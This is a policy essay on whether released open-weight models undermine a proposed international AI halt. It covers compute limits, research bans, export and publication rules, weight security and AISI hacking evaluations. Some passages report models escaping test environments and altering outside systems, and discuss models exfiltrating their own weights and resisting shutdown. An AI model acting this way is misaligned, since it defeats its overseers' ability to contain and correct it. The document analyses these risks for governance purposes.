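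A memory cap would fix a weakness in the sixteen-chip rule. Scher and colleagues measure a group of chips only by its speed, because they think memory matters less. A desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory can hold a compressed trillion-weight model but counts as only a small fraction of sixteen H100s. Because training takes more memory than running a model, a cap might let people run released models but make the largest ones hard to train. The range of such caps would be narrow, because people can train part of a model at a time, and a cap low enough to prevent this would probably also stop many people from running large models at home.

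### Lowering the limits later

Scher and colleagues expect the limits to change. The technical body would test new models trained within them to see how much capability a given number of FLOP produced. If it found unexpected progress, it could propose lower thresholds or a smaller permitted group of chips. In an emergency, its director could make the change immediately for thirty days. Extending it would require approval from an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

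*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a council of fifteen countries confirm such a change by majority vote, so no single country could block it. But the United States and China might refuse to let thirteen other governments decide how they use their own chips. The companion version would also let a developer go ahead with a planned training run if the international agency did not respond within thirty days, whereas the November draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

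The companion version also notes that its sixteen-chip limit is twice what the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possible later limit. Halving the limit to eight would double the time a private owner would need to reach 10^23 FLOP, to nearly five months. It would also bring many more owners under the rule, and they would be the hardest for governments to find. If progress is threefold a year, the gain would last less than eight months.

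If a stronger model reached the public during a halt, the technical body could lower its limit on post-training, since less added work would be needed to make something dangerous. But a lower limit would not undo training already done, so people could still start from the stronger model.

### How a released base affects breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to build a forbidden system after breaking a halt. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react.

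Breakout time depends mainly on how many chips a government has. Training limits do little to lengthen it, because a government that has expelled the inspectors will ignore them. At the speed assumed in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and reach the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about two months. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because Scher and colleagues think governments can monitor the chips. Their draft would keep the chips in a limited number of known places, where other countries could disable them, by force as a last resort. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender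 its large groups of chips before leaving.

A released base model shortens breakout time by making pre-training unnecessary, but the time saved depends on who uses it. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take eleven days with 10,000 chips of the type DeepSeek used, and about seven months with 512. A large state would save a week or two. A government that could seize a closed frontier model from one of its own companies would save no time, because it would start from that stronger model instead.

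So released base models mainly benefit groups with few chips and no frontier model of their own. These groups save both the computing time and the experiments needed to learn how to train a good base. They would still have to turn that base into a model that a halt forbids. Even Cursor, with far more computing power, only matched the existing frontier in programming, and a halt is meant to prevent models well beyond that. A released base therefore helps a small group reach the frontier much more than it helps the group go past it.

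In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI argues that countries that refused to join the agreement could not train frontier models in a reasonable time if the coalition denied them chips. Their existing chips would also wear out. A hostile country might make up for its lack of chips with better algorithms, but MIRI thinks that would take many years. The post does not discuss released base models, which would give such a country a better start because its researchers could skip the stage that needs the most chips and concentrate on post-training methods.

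### Restricting research

The draft's research restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. An international office would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind.

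A research ban would stop the development of new methods but not the use of published ones. Anyone could still apply DeepSeek's published reinforcement learning recipe to a newer base model, as long as the run was small enough to need no approval. Released models would probably keep improving for a while as people applied the methods available when the halt began.

The argument that a ban is enforceable rests on how few people do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier models. Agencies could interview these people, check where they work and pay them to do something else. The payments have a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which a group of governments set up in 1994 to give Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026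 conference papers describes one that examines more than twenty ways for countries to check one another's compliance, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. It singles out whistleblower protection as easy to introduce.

Frontier pre-training is fairly easy to monitor because it needs a large organisation, but post-training research can be done on a much smaller scale. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them could use a few chips to test a fine-tuning idea on a released model. Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might run secret programmes. MIRI proposes making it illegal to fund, host or teach banned research anywhere, so that a researcher who moved abroad would still risk arrest.

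Barnett's larger worry is that AI systems will do the research themselves. Clark (2026), in issue 468 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*, described progress on PostTrainBench, which tests the kind of work a halt would be meant to limit. An AI agent gets one graphics chip and ten hours to improve a small released model by post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% in March 2026 and Opus 5 reached 34.1%. With a system called Locus, from the company Intology, Opus 5 reached 44.7%. Intology says that with more computing power, Locus produced models that did better overall than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B.

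That model has only 1.7 billion weights, and success with it may not carry over to a model several hundred times larger. But the scores more than quadrupled in under a year, and ten hours on an H100 is less than 1/250 of the draft's reporting threshold. If the agents keep improving, a ban that works by tracking a few thousand people will miss much of the research.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. The precedents they cite show some of the drawbacks. Until 1996 the United States controlled cryptography as a weapon, which held back private companies' use of it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on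 the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a law violates free speech. A ban on AI research would raise the same question and affect many more people, because far more work on AI than ever worked on nuclear weapons.

General research would also be hard to separate from specialised research. Many medical and scientific tools build on general language models, so a ban on improving those models would slow improvements to the tools too. AI safety researchers need to experiment with how models learn, and some of their discoveries make models more capable.

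Distributed training also has ordinary uses. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* describes how it could combine European chips now scattered across clusters too small for frontier work. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating. Utilities are also more willing to supply power to several smaller sites than to one enormous one. The draft would still let European companies train within its limits at monitored sites, but it would stop them from developing the methods that make the best use of scattered sites. European governments might think the agreement preserves the lead of the two countries running it.

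The alternative to restricting research is to keep lowering the limit on chips. If progress continued at threefold a year, a government would have to cut the sixteen-chip limit to about half an H100 after three years and a fifth of one after four to keep the same assurance. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by the fourth year the limit would reach ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor such computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

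## What would it take to stop further releases?

Limits on training and research would achieve much less if developers could still publish the stronger models they already have. When a halt began, several companies would hold closed models well ahead of the best open ones. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GLM-5.2, then a leading open model, by nine points on one index. If Anthropic published Fable 5's weights during a halt, the capability available to everyone would rise by about that much without any new training, and nobody could undo the release. The same would happen if someone stole the weights and posted them.

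A halt that tolerates existing open models needs a separate rule for new ones. The rule would have to specify which models are too capable to publish and who decides, and bind every country whose companies publish strong models. The American, European and Chinese approaches to open releases differ widely.

| Rule | Models covered | What it means for an open release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
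| US export rule of January 2025 | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Nothing | Rescinded |
| US review of new models | Not public, reportedly closed models only | Nothing | Final since August 2026, voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Stricter duties, normally above 10^25 FLOP | Developer must assess and reduce risks | In force |
| China's draft export catalogue | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion weights or a global top-ten ranking | Registration now, an automatic licence later | Proposal, with registration already required |

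### American policy

In 2024 the NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, advised the government to watch open-weight models before restricting them. It recommended that officials collect evidence about the models' abilities and the gap between open and closed models, compare that evidence with set thresholds, and change policy only if the risks became significant enough.

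In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced the first American control on weights, requiring licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule exempted freely available weights, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, argues that exemptions like this made the control largely symbolic, since every well-known open-weight family qualified automatically.

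The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since guarding a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. This meant that a company in any country could reduce the number of American models the rule controlled by releasing the weights of a strong model of its own.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with most of it. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, two days before several requirements were due to take effect, and told its officials not to enforce them. The control on weights remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when a BIS rule formally removing it took effect, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

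In the meantime the administration had come close to acting against Chinese open models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on such companies. Two days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's best models. That complaint about copying would not apply to a strong open model that a Chinese company had trained entirely by itself.

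The administration then set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the administration finished the framework in August 2026 but does not plan to publish it. According to a leak, the framework leaves out open-weight models. Park's *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review* (2026), on the trade site Forkast, reports that reviews of closed models last thirty days, but outsiders cannot check that figure without the framework's text.

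If the reports are right, a developer can avoid review by publishing its model's weights and so giving up control of the model. MacCarthy points to Meta as an example. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which the review would apparently not cover. Meta could fix a fault in the closed model for all its users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but it could not do so for the open one.

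### Where export controls can reach

The order that took Fable 5 offline was the first US export control on an AI model, as Lawfare noted at the time. It used a procedure in the export regulations that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the order left open whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to a model on an American server and gets a reply.

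Sending the weights abroad is a much clearer case of an export. But US export regulations generally do not cover "published" technology, which anyone can get and pass on without restriction. If Commerce ordered a company not to publish a model, the company could argue that publication would take the weights outside the regulations. The government could close this gap by changing the definition, as it has for encryption, where some published software stays controlled until its publisher meets certain conditions. A rule for weights could likewise require a licence to publish a model above some level of capability.

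Such a rule would bind companies that operate in the United States. To reach foreign developers, the government would have to act through hosts, cloud companies and controls on chips. Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, and policy has since moved in that direction. The rule that abolished the control on weights also tightened the controls on computing power. It requires sellers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

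BIS set that amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the 16 bits in each number, so the limit is around 760 H100s per data centre. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of similar speed to train DeepSeek-V3, nearly three times the limit, but only 512 for the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1. The rule could therefore make it harder for Chinese companies to rent enough chips abroad to train a new base model, but it would still allow a project like R1. Holland & Knight notes that the limit also applies to separate sites that work as one pool, so a company renting out chips could not avoid it by splitting them between two linked buildings.

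Chip controls slow a company down but don't stop it from publishing the models it does train. Just Security argued in August 2026 that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases have spread development across every continent. That is a strong objection to a policy meant to keep the United States ahead, but a halt has a different aim. If China took part, the two governments could stop Chinese companies from publishing stronger models without relying on chip shortages.

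### Are weights protected speech?

An American law against publishing a model would face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of speech. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*, a cryptography case from the 1990s. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program was speech, and that the export licensing rules were an unlawful "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision, and the government loosened its rules before the judges could settle the question.

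Weights differ from source code in ways that could help the government in court. Programmers write and read code, but a training process produces weights, and nobody can read a trillion of them to see how a model works. A court might therefore treat a weights file more like a machine than a book. The developer could answer that scientists publish weights so that other scientists can study them, and that the law protects plenty of material most people can't read, including mathematics and sheet music.

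Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers model weights, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required licensing bodies to decide quickly, give applicants prompt access to a judge, and justify any refusal in court. A halt could work under these conditions if developers had to wait for the decision before publishing. The recent American measures fit the conditions badly, because the June order was a letter that the public saw only when Bloomberg obtained it, and the review framework is secret.

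Joining an international agreement would not get around the problem, since a treaty cannot override the Constitution. But the government would have a better chance of defending a narrow ban on models that had failed a published test than a general ban on open weights.

### Open models under the EU's AI Act

Of the three laws, only the EU's already places safety duties on the strongest open models. The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model carries "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can contest this. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

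The table of open models near the beginning shows several trained with 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold. Newer ones used more. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese models with the most training compute reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, double the threshold. The duties apply to these models' developers if they offer them in the EU.

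Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that builds on someone else's model also becomes responsible as a provider if its added training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Cursor's Composer 2, with about three times its base model's computation, would be well over that threshold, while a project like DeepSeek's R1, at about 5% by chip time, would fall below it.

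These EU rules do not forbid open releases. A developer that has assessed the risks and judged them acceptable may publish its model, and the regulator can object afterwards, when people already have copies. To support a halt, the EU would need to require developers to wait for approval before release.

### China registers releases but does not yet refuse them

The Chinese government's policy matters more than any other because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. The government officially supports open release. After American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale, China's commerce ministry replied in September 2026 that the country encourages openness (translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

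On October 16, 2026 the same ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the draft. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities. The draft would ban exports of some tools outright, including AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure.

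ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP, but four had more than 2 trillion weights, among them Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The weight condition makes sense for companies short of chips, because they favour very large mixture-of-experts models, and a count of operations understates how capable these are. A developer could get around it by keeping a model just under 2 trillion weights. The top-ten condition is harder to predict, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count and includes measures such as how often customers use a model.

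China's draft export controls on AI make generous exceptions for open releases. The Ministry of Commerce says, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that the controls don't cover AI technology already in the public domain. A company that wants to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic licence and could release it almost as soon as it had filed. The ministry says the rules are meant to keep AI under human control and encourage open source.

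Until the new list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be a way to cover open releases, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to state media cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal in early December.

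ChinaTalk points out that the exception for technology already in the public domain gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Some companies have instead become more cautious. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company earns more from a flagship that customers can't run themselves.

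The draft is therefore far from a limit on releases, but it would give the government much of what it would need to impose one. Officials would know which companies planned to publish large models, and could stop a release by refusing a licence that they now promise to grant automatically.

Whether China would do so in an agreement with the United States is a separate question. The two governments had planned AI safety talks for September 2026, and MacCarthy suggested using them to cooperate on controlling dangerous models, including open ones. Axios reported that month, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two sides had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, but neither is a commitment about published weights. In October, the Chinese commerce ministry said it was willing to work with other countries on the spread of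 AI technology and loss of control over it, and a commitment about published weights would fall under those subjects.

### The arguments for and against open release

In July 2026, supporters of open models published an open letter defending them. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led a wider campaign against the restrictions that officials had hinted at. MacCarthy says this campaign is part of the reason the White House left open models out of its review.

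Anthropic took a position closer to Nvidia's than many people expected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He said those "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He wanted governments to control exports of powerful chips, prevent industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Like Nvidia, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue, since it competes with open models and says rivals have distilled its models.

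Both companies oppose a blanket ban, but Amodei's proposal would still restrict some releases, because a required test has little purpose if a developer can publish a model that fails it. The disagreement that matters for a halt is about who would run the tests and how capable a model would have to be to fail them.

One argument for open release is competition. MacCarthy, who wants reviews, accepts that open models let small companies adapt AI to specialised uses that a large supplier might ignore. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, which closed companies rarely allow, and can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Governments also value independence. Lawfare reports that two days after the order against Fable 5, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Open models also help cybersecurity defenders, as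 one helped Hugging Face in July.

A halt would strengthen some of these arguments. If governments froze training and releases on the same day, the strongest models would stay with a handful of mostly American companies during the halt, and customers in Brazil or France could not expect an open model to catch up. A government could reduce the harm to them by requiring the companies to offer access on fair terms, but they would still depend on a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

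The main argument against open release is that nobody can enforce safeguards on a published model or take it back. Defenders of open models sometimes turn the point about safeguards into an argument against reviews, since a safety test proves little if users can strip out the safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around safeguards on closed models, for example by fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, because a company can suspend a customer who tries it and retrain its filters. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss, because that shows what an attacker could do with it.

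Developers can also leave dangerous skills out of a model, as Tencent and Moonshot say they have begun to do with hacking. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method eliminates the risk. This is somewhat urgent, because CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Removing hacking skills will also make a model less useful to the people defending those organisations.

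### Theft and leaks

A ban on publishing would not cover leaked weights. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-weight model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of his company's models and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had hidden a watermark in the file. A watermark can help a company find the source of a leak, but by then other people have their own copies.

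Both leaks began with someone who had permission to use the weights, so the simplest precaution is to give fewer people copies. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues made this one of their main recommendations in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model, and defined five levels of security. They judged that companies would need years of further work to reach the top level, at which they could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

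Another precaution is a limit on outgoing data, like the one Anthropic announced in 2025. The limit can be low because the text a model writes takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a data centre that writes a million tokens per second for its customers sends out four megabytes per second. At that rate, a thief would need almost three days to copy one terabyte of weights. If security staff would notice any extra traffic above one per cent of the normal rate, the theft would take more than nine months. The limit does nothing against an employee who walks out with a portable drive, so the company also has to control who can reach the machines.

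Models may eventually leak their own weights. In 2026 several models escaped their test environments, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the incidents MacCarthy describes, models gained access to outside systems, with no sign that any had copied its own weights. But a closed model skilled enough to break into another company could also try to send out its own weights, and it would already be running on the machines that hold them.

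A halt would make closed weights more attractive to steal. A government that agreed to stop training could no longer legally match a rival's best model, and stealing a file would be far cheaper than building a secret data centre. The stolen model would also keep its value while the halt lasted.

Security rules can get weaker as open models improve. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, published in 2025, exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is already available for download. That is reasonable for a model that adds nothing to what the public already has. During a halt, though, one leak of a strong model would release the developers of all weaker models from those commitments, including some whose models could still be dangerous in a field where the leaked one was poor.

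Checking compliance with a halt also creates new opportunities to steal models. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the international body could ask developers for copies of a model during training, and each copy would need the same protection as the original. Inspectors could reduce the risk by testing the model on the developer's own machines instead of taking a copy, but they would then have to trust that the machines were running the declared model. Serving customers adds to the risk, because companies that sell access to their models usually keep copies in many data centres, some owned by cloud partners. A halt that required the highest level of security would probably force these companies to serve customers from fewer sites, which would cost money and slow the service for people far away.

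## Have releases so far put a halt out of reach, or would a later one?

Rules on publication and security protect only the models that are still closed. If the models already in public hands are enough to defeat a halt, those rules come too late. Several writers in 2026 argued roughly this, and their reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. The weights of strong AI models are already public.
2. Nobody can recall them.
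3. A halt must prevent what these models make possible.
4. So a halt would fail.

The weights of strong models are public, and nobody can recall them. Whether that puts a halt out of reach depends on what the halt is meant to prevent, and the people who argue that it does have different things in mind.

### The case that it is already too late

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who had proposed an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mallaby warned that companies trailing the frontier could build automated hacking systems on open-weight models, and hoped that talks with China would prevent this. The essay answers that Chinese hackers have already used such a program against Taiwanese government websites, so "the pausers, moreover, are already too late." It adds that because cyberattacks are already common, no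 sane leader would give up advanced security tools and rely on someone else to punish attackers.

The Free Beacon also doubts that treaties work. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified the non-proliferation treaty, and four more have acquired them since. In its view, American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to limit the spread. But four new nuclear states in more than fifty years is slow, and supporters of a halt would gladly accept a delay that long for superintelligence. However, they also believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so a halt would fail if even one were built, while the nuclear treaty is still in force after four more states acquired weapons.

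Muhammad Amir makes a more careful case in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He considers a coordinated slowdown that covers only the most capable systems, begins at agreed risk thresholds and relies on checks among the few parties able to build such systems. He expects it to fail because neither the United States nor China could confirm that the other had stopped. He argues that an inspector can examine the centrifuges at a nuclear plant, but AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread across the world economy. He proposes that governments instead agree on limits that each country has its own reasons to keep, such as requiring a person to authorise any use of lethal force.

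Amir treats released models as one example of knowledge that has already spread, and thinks the lack of trust matters more. His argument is weakest on computing power, because, as Barnett points out, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which inspectors could visit. Data and algorithms are as dispersed as Amir says, but a halt on large training runs doesn't need to control them as tightly as computing power.

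In June, Uren (2026) drew a similar conclusion about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren took the warning to mean that they no longer thought anyone could keep AI's hacking skills out of the wrong hands, and he agreed. He was writing about limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos models, not a halt on development.

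### What does a halt have to prevent?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. A released model that helps criminals write malicious software does not defeat this aim. The draft would leave existing models in use, and Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. Some forecasters they cite expect such a system between 2028 and 2033.

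A released model could defeat this kind of halt if it were so close to superintelligence that someone could get there with a little hidden training, or if it were good enough at AI research to discover methods that make the limits on training useless. Nobody has shown that any published model meets either condition. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further progress in AI could weaken it.

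The Free Beacon is right that a halt cannot undo the spread of hacking tools. It would not prevent misuse at today's level, since it would not stop a fraudster or hacker who already has a copy of GLM-5.2. But it would slow the growth of what attackers can do and give defenders time to find and repair flaws with the best closed models. Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face's staff did with GLM-5.2 when they dealt with the July break-in (Udinmwen, 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*). The spread of existing tools is therefore a poor reason to allow stronger ones.

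A third possible aim is to keep one country ahead. Released models make this harder, because a foreign company can start from a base only a few months behind the frontier. Amir adds that controls on chips did not stop China either. Within a year of the tighter American rules, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. The Free Beacon criticises a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, arguing that it would let other countries overtake American companies. That is a good objection to a halt in one country. Scher and colleagues share it, though they admit that their own proposed agreement would also give up the American lead. A government that cares most about staying ahead therefore has a reason to refuse a halt, whether or not anyone has published weights.

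### Barnett's account of a dangerous release

Barnett thinks a halt is still possible but that a future release could make it impossible. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it is already dangerous or if someone could modify it to become so. This includes a model that seems harmless at release, if someone could later train it into a capable AI researcher.

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the option of restraining AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, such as a country's refusal to accept inspections, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. He rates five "almost impossible" to reverse:

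- continued algorithmic progress;
- new AI methods, including inference scaling;
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of a model that can operate without people.

Training a dangerous model counts as almost irreversible because nobody can prove they have deleted it. Releasing one is even harder to reverse, since governments would have to monitor every chip cluster able to run it, and Barnett thinks a small unmonitored cluster very likely could.

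Barnett worries most about the release of a model that can operate without people and also has dangerous abilities. Such a model could acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. A less capable model might spread widely and do little harm. But if a dangerous one spread, governments might consider desperate measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that examined shutting down the internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground. He doubts that even these would work, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

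Barnett also argues that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before its developer trains it, or how to measure whether a model could start building dangerous successors by itself. He therefore recommends that governments act early.

Because of this uncertainty, neither Barnett nor the people who say it is already too late can show whether the world has passed the point of no return. An opponent could add that a warning with no visible trigger would justify restrictions at any time, which makes it hard for politicians to know when restrictions are worth their drawbacks. Barnett partly avoids this objection because he proposes starting with steps that impose little burden, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and keeping chip manufacturing in few places.

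His plan assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, but he gives no test results to support this. If a published model is that dangerous, his reasoning implies that it may already be too late for a halt. The best public evidence on this concerns hacking.

### How well open models hack

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two open models were Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of it, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with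 up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI's longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

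AISI summarised the gap as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It trusts the network result less than the results on short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April.

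Those advances are clear from results on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their results (CAISI, 2026) also cover GLM-5.2 and the best closed models of the time.

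| Model | Weights | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | closed | – | first model to finish |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | closed | – | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | open | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | open | 17 | 1 |
| Best two closed models by summer 2026 | closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 completed the attack once, about three months after the first closed model did. CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. It was much less reliable than the best closed models, and even further behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. AISI and CAISI tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored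 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

### GLM-5.3 and the hardened network

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights.

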